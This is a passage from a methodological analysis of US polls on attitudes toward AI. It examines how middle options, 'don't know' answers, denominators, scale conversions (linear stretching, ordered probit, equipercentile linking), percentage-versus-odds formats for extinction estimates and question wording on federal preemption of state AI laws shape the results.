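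Asking about harm and benefit separately avoids the ambiguity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did this in a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 48.6% rated AI very or extremely risky for society. Those respondents could also rate it highly beneficial. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reviews studies in which the same person holds both positive and negative views of AI, and describes this as a common finding. But a risk rating can't be converted into "more harm than good" without the same person's benefit rating, and topline results don't show how each person answered both questions.

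"Don't know" answers are more common in some groups than in others. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI in day-to-day life, 17% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI gave no answer, compared with 5% of those who said they knew a great deal. Women gave no answer more often than men (13% to 9%). The rate was 30% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and no higher than 11% in any younger generation.

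Correcting for leaving out these respondents barely changes the result, even though they resemble people with unusual opinions. Those who know hardly anything about AI are the most negative when they do answer, by 61% to 22%. If the undecided in each knowledge group split the way the rest of that group did, the share choosing harm would rise only from 61.9% to 62.2%.

The same adjustment barely changes how the middle option is allocated. Allocating Annenberg's middle separately among non-users, light users and heavy users sends 67% of it to the negative side, compared with 68% under simple proportional allocation. Matching Quinnipiac would require 51%. How often people use AI evidently doesn't capture what distinguishes the ambivalent from those who take a side. Finer breakdowns by age or party might capture more of it, but a question that presses people to choose would show directly which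 way they lean.

Some "don't know" answers are also temporary. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July, but could compare expectations about AI's impact for only 1,089 of them, presumably because the other 152 (12%) were unsure at least once. In each wave, 8% or 9% were unsure. If the same people had been unsure both times, only about 9% would have dropped out of the comparison. So perhaps a third or more of those unsure in one wave gave an opinion in the other.

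The mode of interview affects how many people end up in the "don't know" category. Quinnipiac's two-sided question left 11% without an answer, while the two-sided question in the October poll left about 1%. Quinnipiac interviews by telephone, where respondents can volunteer "I don't know". Online respondents who see only two sides have to skip the question to avoid choosing, and few do. Survey researchers call a "don't know" that respondents can volunteer an implicit option, and a visible "not sure" button an explicit one. According to the literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, it is unresolved whether an explicit option makes data better or worse. Many of the researchers it covers think a visible option loses real opinions, but several studies found no effect on quality.

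When a poll offers a middle option but no "don't know", some respondents who don't know choose the middle option. In a small study, *Validating the Perceived Active School Travel Enablers and Barriers–Parent (PASTEB–P) Questionnaire*, parents asked for a neutral option, and one explained why by saying "I do not know". Pew's question about daily life offers "equally concerned and excited" but no "not sure", so its 37% probably includes some people with no opinion. Annenberg's 35% should include fewer, because its respondents could say they were unsure.

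### A majority made by the denominator

Dropping respondents shrinks the number that percentages are calculated from, which can create a majority without anybody changing their mind. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 40,960 people in the sample, from 24 countries, 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad. Another 4,730 had not heard of AI, 1,963 didn't know, 392 gave no answer, and 72 were not asked or had no data available. The share who said good is 47% of the full sample but 57% of those who said good or bad.

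| Who counts | People | Share answering "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Those who said good or bad | 33,803 | 57% |
| Those asked, except people who had not heard of AI | 36,158 | 54% |
| Everyone in the sample | 40,960 | 47% |

These figures use raw counts, and weighting the respondents leaves the first row at 57.4%. All three percentages are correct, but only the first two support the claim that "most people think AI is good for humanity." "Good" leads "bad" in every row, by 12 points even in the full sample (47% to 35%).

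A change of denominator can also reverse a comparison between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sort the 24 countries into three groups by their values. Among people who gave a verdict, the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco is the most favourable, at 65.7%. The group that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden reaches 61.0%. But in the first group only 82.5% had a verdict, counting those who had not heard of AI, and in the second 94.2% did. Multiplying the figures gives roughly 54% favourable in the first group and 57% in the second, so the order flips. (The products are approximate because the published figures are averages over countries.)

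The "not heard of AI" answers may not be comparable across countries. Morocco and Singapore recorded none, which probably reflects the questionnaire or the interviewing there more than how well people know AI. Counting "don't know" as having no view changes the estimated share of people with a verdict by up to 32.4 points.

American polls have fewer such answers, so the effect is smaller, but it can still matter. Annenberg keeps everyone in its denominator, including those who refused to answer. If it left out the "not sure" group, its negative share would rise from 39% to 42%. Anyone pooling polls should specify the denominator of the target quantity ("of all US adults" or "of US adults who took a side") and recalculate every poll to match.

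### Whether negative views lead however the question is put

In a November 2026 article for the research publication Our World in Data, Roser concluded from five of these polls, all but Verasight's, that more Americans are negative than positive about AI no matter how pollsters ask. In two of the five, Gallup's and Annenberg's, the negative share is only 39%.

His claim is about which side is ahead, and most of the recoding rules can't change that. Dropping the middle divides both sides by the same number, and splitting it evenly adds the same number to both. Only the bounds allow a different result. If everyone in Gallup's middle chose "more good", good would lead by 61% to 39%. But good would lead only if fewer than 21% of the middle chose harm, and the estimates above range from 36% to 69%. In the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos polls, the negative side already has more than half of the whole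 sample, so no allocation could change which side is ahead.

The harder tests come from polls that Roser left out. Verasight found 37% disagreeing that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 35% agreeing. The margin of error on the lead between two answers to the same question is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

With shares of 0.374 and 0.354 and 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the lead is 5.3 points before any allowance for weighting, so a 2-point lead is a tie. The count of the negative side is also generous, because people who see an even balance could reasonably disagree, as with the 2025 Ipsos statement. That Ipsos poll was also a tie (42% to 41%), but it is a year older than Roser's polls, so on its own it can't show that a question asked in 2026 would tie.

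Roser deliberately excluded such polls. He took only probability samples, and Verasight mixes people it recruits at random, by post and text message, with people it finds through online targeting. To justify the rule, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, when Pew found 3% on its own panel. This is a good reason to distrust opt-in estimates of rare beliefs, which a few careless or insincere respondents can inflate many times over, but a weaker reason to expect an error of 15 or 20 points on a question where opinion is divided.

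Opt-in panels don't always produce ties either. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, drawbacks led benefits by 36% to 25%. The Verasight and 2025 Ipsos polls also both asked respondents to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, as did the Second Raven poll that found 50% to 20% in favour of AI. When NBC News asked registered voters in early 2026 whether the risks outweigh the benefits or the benefits outweigh the risks, 57% chose risks and 34% benefits, as Smith (2026) reported in *Poll*. That is almost the same comparison as Verasight's, but the lead is 23 points instead of 2. Registered voters are not the whole public and the polls were two months apart, but neither difference seems big enough to account for the gap.

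Napolitan News Service (2025) published a December 2025 poll that asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 41% to 40%, with 14% saying neither and 6% not sure. The example may have affected the answers, since naming a chatbot invites people to judge a tool they have used. Timing may matter too, because "good" led by 20 points when the same question was asked the previous July.

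Differences in what people are asked to judge weaken Roser's headline more than the middle option does. The October poll behind his 57% to 42% split also asked whether AI is good or bad for respondents personally, and ABC News reports a tie, with 50% saying good and 49% bad. Quinnipiac's respondents were nearly even on health care (45% more harm, 43% more good). In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. All three are probability polls from 2026.

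"No matter how you ask" is therefore too strong, but a narrower claim holds up well. In 2026, when pollsters with probability samples asked American adults for an overall verdict on AI and let them choose between two opposing sides, the negative side led by 15 to 43 points. Whether the negative side has a majority is less certain, because that depends on how the poll handles the middle option and which respondents are counted in the percentages.

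Comparing only the strongest answers avoids the middle option, since hardly anyone who feels strongly would have picked it. In the October poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. On the personal question, which was tied overall, 15% chose the most negative answer and 3% the most positive. In Verasight's poll, where the overall result was nearly tied, 13% strongly disagreed that the benefits outweigh the risks and 8% strongly agreed, a gap larger than the margin of error of about 3 points. Napolitan's voters were the exception, with 16% answering "very bad" and 15% "very good".

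## Converting different concern and probability scales

The strongest answers to two polls are directly comparable only if they are equally strong. In September 2026, three polls about the dangers of AI offered Americans the answers "very concerned", "almost certain" and "very serious", respectively, which don't mean the same thing. To compare such results, an analyst has to convert one scale into another. Polls on whether AI threatens human survival are a hard test of the conversion methods because pollsters have asked about it in so many ways.

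### The same fear on different scales

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. They had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if respondents thought AI could end humanity. The result was 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. YouGov fairly calls this almost identical, but the second poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, and the simultaneous changes could have offset each other, so question order may still have had a small effect.

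Four polls covered the dangers of AI again in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. Quinnipiac asked about human survival. For Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the top three answers, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds the bottom of the scale. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for The Economist, report on harm and risk more generally.

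| Poll (September 2026) | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published on the 30th | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not concerned at all |
| Politico, 13th–15th | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small to none |
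| CBS News with YouGov, published on the 18th | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| The Economist with YouGov, 18th–21st | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |

Only the Quinnipiac and Politico polls ask about the survival of humanity. The CBS question covers harm of any size, and the Economist question covers AI risks of any kind. Even the Quinnipiac and Politico polls don't meet the grouping rule, because Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and Politico asked for something close to a probability. Readers will compare the headline results anyway (73% concerned, about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk), so this section examines what converting between the two scales can and can't do.

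### What a net figure hides

Both headlines are net figures, and the weaker answer often supplies most of the total.

| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Net | Share of the net from "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, AI ending the human race | 19% | 27% | 46% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, AI in general | 38% | 42% | 80% | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, AI and human survival | 38% | 35% | 73% | 48% |

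Net concern among Quinnipiac's respondents was 7 points lower for human survival than for AI in general. The share who were very concerned was the same in both polls, so the whole difference comes from the share who were somewhat concerned.

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but that includes 26% who called it moderate. Only 37% called it significant or almost certain. The combined figure also exaggerates the political divide at the top of the scale. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, but Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

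People can say they are "somewhat concerned" about a threat without worrying much about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). That ranking needs no conversion because the same people rated every cause on the same scale.

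Net figures can also differ by a point from the sum of their published parts, because pollsters add the shares before rounding them. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, it published a net of 41%, although the parts were 14% and 26%.

### Stretching every scale to 0–100

The simplest conversion, linear stretching, places the weakest answer at 0, the strongest at 100 and the others at equal distances between them. With *k* answers, numbered from 1 for the weakest, answer *j* gets the value

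100 × (*j* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

The analyst then averages these values, weighting each by the share of people who gave that answer and leaving out those who gave none.

Quinnipiac's scale has four answers, which get the values 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The average is

(38 × 100 + 35 × 66.7 + 14 × 33.3 + 11 × 0) / 98 = 67.3

The divisor is 98 because 2% of respondents took no position. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) repeated the April question with 1,989 adults that November. The results were 18%, 25%, 24%, 23% and 11%, which in YouGov's usual order run from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", with "not sure" last. The average for respondents who had a view is 47.4, about 20 points below Quinnipiac's.

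The equal distances are an assumption, since nothing in the data shows that the step from "not at all" to "not so concerned" is as large as the step from "somewhat" to "very". If "somewhat" is scored only 50 and "not so concerned" 20, Quinnipiac's average drops to 59.5 and YouGov's to 39.2. Both fall by about 8 points, but the gap between them stays at about 20. Stretching is therefore fairly safe for comparing two polls with nearly the same answer options, although the averages mean little by themselves.

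Stretching does much worse when the answer options differ, as they do in Politico's poll. "Very small to no risk" might be one option or two that were merged in the reports. With one, the scale has four steps and the average is 45.9; with two, it has five steps and the average is between 52.9 and 59.4, depending on how the 22% divided. So the same published results can produce averages 13 points apart. Stretching would also put "almost certain" and "very concerned" both at 100, but a person can be very concerned about something they think has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

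The method needs the full distribution of answers, which many reports leave out. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned when YouGov asked the extinction question in late 2024. Based on that figure alone, the average could be as low as 24, if all of the 36% were somewhat concerned and everyone else was not at all concerned, or as high as 57, if all of the 36% were very concerned and everyone else was not very concerned.

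### From shares to cutpoints

The ordered-probit method drops the equal distances and makes an assumption about people instead. The analyst supposes that every respondent has a position on an unobserved scale of concern, known as latent opinion, and that these positions form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Respondents above a certain level answer "very concerned". Those between that level and a lower one answer "somewhat concerned". These levels are the cutpoints, and the toplines determine where they lie:

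cutpoint = Φ⁻¹(1 − share giving that answer or a stronger one)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a fraction into the point on the bell curve with that fraction of people below it, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. In April 2023, 19% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned, so 81% lay below the upper cutpoint, and Φ⁻¹(0.81) = 0.88. 46% were somewhat or very concerned, so 54% lay below the cutpoint for "somewhat", and Φ⁻¹(0.54) = 0.10.

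| Cutpoint | YouGov, April 2023 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between "very" and "somewhat" | 0.88 (19% above) | 0.31 (38% above) | 0.57 |
| Between "somewhat" and anything weaker | 0.10 (46% above) | −0.61 (73% above) | 0.71 |

Quinnipiac's cutpoints are lower by 0.57 to 0.71 standard deviations, but this large shift does not necessarily reflect growth in concern over three and a half years. The share who are very concerned is Φ((*m* − *c*)/*s*), where *m* is average concern, *s* is its spread and *c* is the cutpoint. Raising the average by half a standard deviation therefore gives the same topline as lowering the cutpoint by that amount. The analyst had to fix *m* at 0 to calculate the cutpoints.

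Several differences between the polls could have lowered the cutpoint without any change in opinion. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could potentially *threaten* human survival, which is easier to be concerned about. Quinnipiac also interviews by telephone, while YouGov interviews online. The shift therefore combines the effects of date, wording and pollster. Separating the pollster effect from the wording effect requires polls that share a pollster or a wording.

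YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with a more recent poll, which gives a rough idea of how much the date could account for. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, or 0.48 standard deviations, and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates moved more than liberals, or concern jumped again just before Quinnipiac's poll, the national change over time was well below 0.57 standard deviations. Wording or pollster probably explains the rest.

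#### Testing the single shift

With only two cutpoints, an analyst can always make the numbers fit by changing the average and the spread, so testing the fit requires a third. The November 2023 poll provides one. The table below leaves out people who gave no view in either poll.

| Cutpoint | YouGov, November 2023 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between "very" and "somewhat" | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
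| Between "somewhat" and "not very" or "not so" | 0.06 | −0.66 | 0.71 |
| Between "not very" or "not so" and "not at all" | −0.66 | −1.21 | 0.56 |

The outer cutpoints moved by the same amount, but the middle one moved further. If all three had shifted by 0.56, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents with a view would have been at least somewhat concerned, but 74% were. If Quinnipiac interviewed about as many people in September as in March, that 5-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

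The labels may be the reason. Quinnipiac's third answer is "not so concerned" and YouGov's is "not very concerned", and more people may choose "somewhat" when the alternative sounds dismissive. Or the bell curve may no longer fit. If liberals grew much more worried and conservatives didn't, the combined distribution would change shape. Either way, the 73% headline depends on the cutpoint that moved out of line.

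#### Using cutpoints to convert

Cutpoints become useful for conversion once somebody has measured the effect of wording directly. Suppose a split-ballot experiment found that Quinnipiac's question makes people sound 0.3 standard deviations more concerned than YouGov's. (No such experiment exists, so the number is only for illustration.) The April 2023 results would then translate into Quinnipiac's terms as follows:

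1. Take YouGov's cutpoints, 0.88 and 0.10.
2. Subtract 0.3 from each, which gives 0.58 and −0.20.
3. Convert back into shares. About 28% of the bell curve lies above 0.58, and 58% lies above −0.20.

The shift raises YouGov's 19% to 28% and its 46% to 58%. The second figure rises more because more people lie near the middle of the bell curve than near its edge. The main advantage of this method over adding a fixed number of percentage points is that it can't push an extreme result above 100% or below zero.

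The method needs less data than stretching. A single net figure is enough to place one cutpoint, so the method can use the 36% from late 2024. It also lets the analyst handle many polls in one statistical model instead of converting them in pairs. But the analyst can't get the 0.3 from the toplines, and any error in it carries over to the converted figures.

### Matching people by rank

Equipercentile linking treats two answers as equivalent if they mark the same rank in the population, without assuming a bell curve. For example, if the most worried 30% choose "very concerned" on one scale and "significant" or higher on another, those answers correspond. Testing companies use this technique to compare scores from different versions of an exam. Ranjit Singh, a survey methodologist, has adapted it for single survey questions, using political interest as his example.

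The September polls by Quinnipiac and Politico can be used to test the conversion. The first step is to add up the percentages giving each answer, starting with the least worried, and divide the running totals by the percentage of respondents whose answers are known. That percentage is 98 for Quinnipiac and 85 for Politico, because The Express Tribune and Landymore don't report the answers of the other 15% of Politico's respondents.

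| Quinnipiac answer | Share giving this answer or a weaker one | Politico answer | Share giving this answer or a weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned at all | 11% | | |
| Not so concerned | 26% | Very small to no risk | 26% |
| Somewhat concerned | 61% | Moderate risk | 56% |
| Very concerned | 100% | Significant risk | 80% |
| | | Almost certain | 100% |

Next, the analyst matches answers by percentile rank. Quinnipiac's two unconcerned answers together cover 26% of people, as does Politico's "very small to no risk", so these are equivalent. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" starts at the 61st percentile, about a fifth of the way up Politico's "significant risk", which runs from the 56th to the 80th. A very concerned person in Quinnipiac's poll therefore corresponds to someone in the upper four-fifths of "significant risk" or in "almost certain".

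Among people with a known answer, 74% were at least somewhat concerned in one poll and 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the other. By this calculation, the 10-point gap between the published figures, 73% and 63%, comes entirely from the 15% of Politico's respondents whose answers neither article reports.

The result is fragile because it depends on how those missing people answered. If they said "don't know", the linking holds. If they chose an answer that the articles left out, such as a "small" risk between "moderate" and "very small", the shares no longer need rescaling and the matches change. Quinnipiac's unconcerned quarter would then include a few people from this extra answer, and "very concerned" would start just below the point where "significant" begins.

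Singh links questions that pollsters have put to random samples of the same population at about the same time, so that any difference in the results comes from the questions. The September polls don't meet that condition. Public First interviewed online in the middle of the month, while Quinnipiac used the telephone and published two weeks later. The link above treats any effect of firm, mode or news coverage as a difference between the scales. It may be right, but the close agreement at 26% could also be luck.

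Even with perfect data, linking can't show that two questions measure the same thing. Answers to any two questions can be ranked, so an analyst could link concern about AI to concern about asteroids just as easily. Coarse scales make linking less precise, since four answers provide only three boundaries and everything between them is interpolated. A link calculated for the whole public also may not work for a part of it. If Democrats and Republicans use "very concerned" differently, each party needs its own link.

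### Borrowing a distribution from a numbered scale

Tineke de Jonge and Ruut Veenhoven, who study surveys of happiness, faced a different version of the problem. Countries had asked about happiness for decades with verbal answers such as "very happy" and later switched to a scale from 0 to 10, which broke the time series. Their reference-distribution method uses a year in which both kinds of question exist to carry the old series over to the new scale. Applied to concern about AI, it would work like this:

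1. Find a poll that asked people to rate their concern about human survival from 0 to 10, with the same population and at the same time as Quinnipiac's question. Its answers are the reference distribution.
2. Find the points on the 0–10 scale where the verbal answers change. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39% of those who answered were very concerned. If the top 39% in the reference poll gave ratings of 7 or more, "very concerned" begins at about 7. If they gave 9 or more, it begins at about 9.
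3. Hold these transition points fixed for every other poll that used Quinnipiac's question.
4. For each of those polls, find the smooth curve between 0 and 10 that comes closest to putting the right share of people between each pair of points. De Jonge and Veenhoven use the beta distribution, a family of curves that can lean to either side. The average of the curve is the poll's result on the 0–10 scale.

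The second step improves on linear stretching by replacing its equal distances with measured ones. But it needs a suitable numbered question, and none of the polls on AI and survival discussed here includes one. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) comes close, with the full four-point scale and 2,177 respondents. However, its question is about "a technology" instead of AI, so nobody can tell how many of the 14% who were very concerned had AI in mind.

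The third step is the risky one for AI because it assumes that "very concerned" always means the same level of concern. That is plausible for happiness but less so for AI, because people's idea of AI has changed within a few years. If people who now say "somewhat concerned" would have said "very concerned" in 2023, fixed transition points would hide a real rise in concern.

### Why concern does not convert into likelihood

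All of these methods can convert one concern scale into another, but converting concern into likelihood is a different problem because concern can also reflect how bad an event would be.

The second YouGov poll of April 2023 asked how likely each of a list of catastrophes was to wipe out humanity and how concerned respondents were about it. The two measures nearly match for some causes. For nuclear weapons, 70% considered this at least somewhat likely and 66% were at least somewhat concerned, and for AI the figures were 44% and 46%. For an act of God, 62% called it likely but only 42% were concerned, presumably because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. A conversion rule based on the answers for nuclear weapons or AI would be off by almost 20 points for an act of God, and there is no way to know in advance which other threats will show a similar gap.

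Questions about likelihood also give different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is less than half of the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll three months later. The obvious explanation is that a moderate risk need not be a likely one. An older Quinnipiac question had only two sides, and The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54% expected AI to threaten humanity and 31% expected it to help. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) has respondents choose between "realistic" and "unrealistic". A respondent who puts the risk at 5% could sensibly answer "moderate" to Politico, "unlikely" to Jain's pollsters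 and "realistic" to YouGov.

### Percentages and odds

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute shows that a poll's format greatly affects the probabilities people give, so even numeric answers may not be comparable across polls.

The institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. For comparison, it surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

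In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample the questions in a different form. It first gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10,000,000 for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

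| Estimate by 2100 | Graduates, as a percentage | Graduates, as "1 in X" | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

The graduates' estimate of extinction risk was 750,000 times as high when given as a percentage as when given as odds. Their percentage was five times the superforecasters' estimate, but their odds implied a risk 150,000 times smaller than that estimate. The experts' and superforecasters' figures don't show which format is better, because they are percentages too.

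The institute changed both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%, which leaves little room for "possible but extremely unlikely". The examples about lightning and presidents could also have lowered answers by prompting people to think in hundreds of thousands and millions. A replication could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another. The sample included only college graduates, and the general public might react differently.

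None of the conversions above can bridge this gap. Linear stretching doesn't help because the answers are already on the same scale. 5% is 1 in 20, and the respondents wrote 1 in 15 million. An analyst could still link the two formats by rank, matching 5% to 1 in 15 million and 2% to 1 in 30 million, but this rule fails for other answers. A straight line through the two matched pairs, drawn on logarithmic scales, turns a 50% chance into about 1 in 2.6 million. Anyone who really thought extinction had a 50% chance would have written "1 in 2", because the first example on the list was a coin toss.

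Linking works when people hold a fairly stable opinion and the scales only label it differently. Here the same group first said that extinction was 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning, then that it was 50 times less likely than dying from lightning. Most of them probably had no particular probability in mind and worked one out from the information in the question. A different list of examples would probably have produced a different median, so no single conversion can link the percentage answers to the odds answers.

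A pooled estimate should therefore combine numeric answers only if they share a format. The Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 result on widespread harm, for example, can be compared with other percentage answers, but it doesn't show what respondents would have answered in odds.

Comparisons within one format are more consistent. The graduates' median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from all causes when they used percentages (2% against 5%), and 50% when they used odds (1 in 30 million against 1 in 15 million). These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any individual's view, and there are only two of them. But the graduates treated AI as a large part of the total danger in both formats, even though their median for the total was 750,000 times lower in odds than in percentages.

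## How wording and one-sided arguments shift policy questions

Wording can also affect answers to policy questions. Many respondents have never thought about the bill a pollster describes, so their answers depend heavily on the description.

The clearest example comes from November 2025, when Congress was considering a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI, known as preemption. The Senate had rejected such a measure 99 to 1 that summer, and supporters now wanted to attach one to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military bill. Four pollsters conducted or published surveys on the idea within six days.

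### Four polls in one week

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), for which YouGov did the fieldwork, found that 57% of voters opposed federal preemption and 19% supported it. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted, found 71% in favour of "a single national development policy" on AI and 29% in favour of policies by "50 individual states". Demand Progress, a campaign group that was leading a coalition against preemption, hired Tavern Research for its *National AI Toplines* (2025), which found that 52% wanted states to be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% did not.

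YouGov also asked 14,928 adults a question of its own. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) gives the results as 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. YouGov normally lists such answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "not sure" last, as it did that same week in *Policy Support* (2025). In that order, 34% supported blocking the states, 36% opposed it and 30% were not sure. The order is an inference, but a safe one for most purposes, since the reverse order would also produce a near tie.

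| Poll (November 2025) | The choice | Federal side | State side | Not sure | Federal side, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, voters, published on the 21st | Whether Congress should use a military spending bill to block state AI laws | 19% | 57% | 24% | 25% |
| YouGov, adults, 26th | Whether the federal government should block state AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% | 49% |
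| Demand Progress, likely voters, 24th–25th | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% | 40% |
| TechNet, registered voters, 22nd–24th | One national AI policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | not offered | 71% |

Support for the federal side ranges from 19% to 71%. Opinion can't have moved that far in a week, and sampling error is only a few points in each poll. Each of the three sponsored polls produced the result that suited its sponsor.

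### The military spending bill

The Institute for Family Studies asked about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill". Some people might oppose that because they dislike military spending or unrelated provisions in big bills, whatever they think of state AI laws. This looks like a good explanation for why opposition was 21 points higher than in YouGov's own question. YouGov did the fieldwork for both, so the choice of polling firm is unlikely to explain the gap.

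Two other results count against it. In June 2025 the institute had asked 763 voters about legislation to block state regulation for ten years, without mentioning any larger bill. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported the same three-to-one opposition. Demand Progress asked about the military bill later in its survey and gave both parties' arguments. Respondents preferred to keep preemption out of the bill by 48% to 30%, an 18-point lead, compared with 17 points on the earlier question that didn't mention the bill. The arguments may have offset an effect of naming the bill, but there is no sign of a large one.

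The difference between voters and adults can't explain the gap either. About six in ten American adults voted in 2024. If 57% of voters opposed preemption, fewer than 5% of non-voters could have opposed it for the figure among all adults to be 36%. The remaining possible explanations are the mention of Congress, the ten-year term in the June version, and the questions respondents had answered beforehand. Outsiders can't check those earlier questions because the institute provides its full methodology only on request.

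Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, had polled 1,022 voters with the firm Echelon Insights that May. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a ten-year block into the budget bill. This is close to the institute's 57%, even though the bill, the sponsor and the fielding firm were all different. Questions that describe a specific provision in a specific bill at least produce similar results.

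### One national policy or fifty

TechNet's question contrasts a single policy with 50 separate ones, which makes the second option sound disorganized, and it doesn't mention blocking anyone. The YouGov and Institute for Family Studies questions instead describe Washington taking away a power that states have. Neither description is false, but a person can want a national AI policy and still object to stopping the states, particularly if Congress has not passed national rules to replace theirs.

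Demand Progress tested this by offering an option that TechNet left out, a federal minimum that states could add to. 53% chose it, 34% chose one national standard that states could not add to, and 13% were not sure. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both states and the federal government to regulate AI, but TechNet's respondents who held that view had to choose one or the other.

Excluding the undecided, 39% of Demand Progress's respondents wanted only a national standard and 61% wanted both. To match TechNet's 71%, the formula for the middle option implies that about half of those who wanted both (32 / 61 = 52%) would have had to choose the national policy when forced to pick one. That is easy to believe, so the two polls are compatible even though their sponsors were on opposite sides.

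In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a neutral version of TechNet's question, whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Of respondents, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure. Among those who chose a side, 78% chose the federal government, much closer to TechNet's 71% than to any other poll's result in the table.

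The party breakdowns confirm that support for federal leadership and support for blocking state laws are different opinions. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to lead (57% to 47%), but they were also more likely to want states to make their own laws (57% to 47% in the Demand Progress poll). In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters opposed preemption, compared with 43% of Donald Trump's. If both kinds of question measured the same opinion, the party that favoured federal leadership more should also have favoured preemption more.

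### No "don't know", and arguments before the question

TechNet's question had no "don't know" option, although most of the others in the same survey did, and 11% to 22% of respondents typically chose it. Even if 30% of the sample had no opinion, as in YouGov's poll, and all of them picked the national policy because they had to choose, it would still lead by 41% to 29% without them. Dropping the undecided from the other polls also leaves those polls far below 71%, as the last column of the first table shows.

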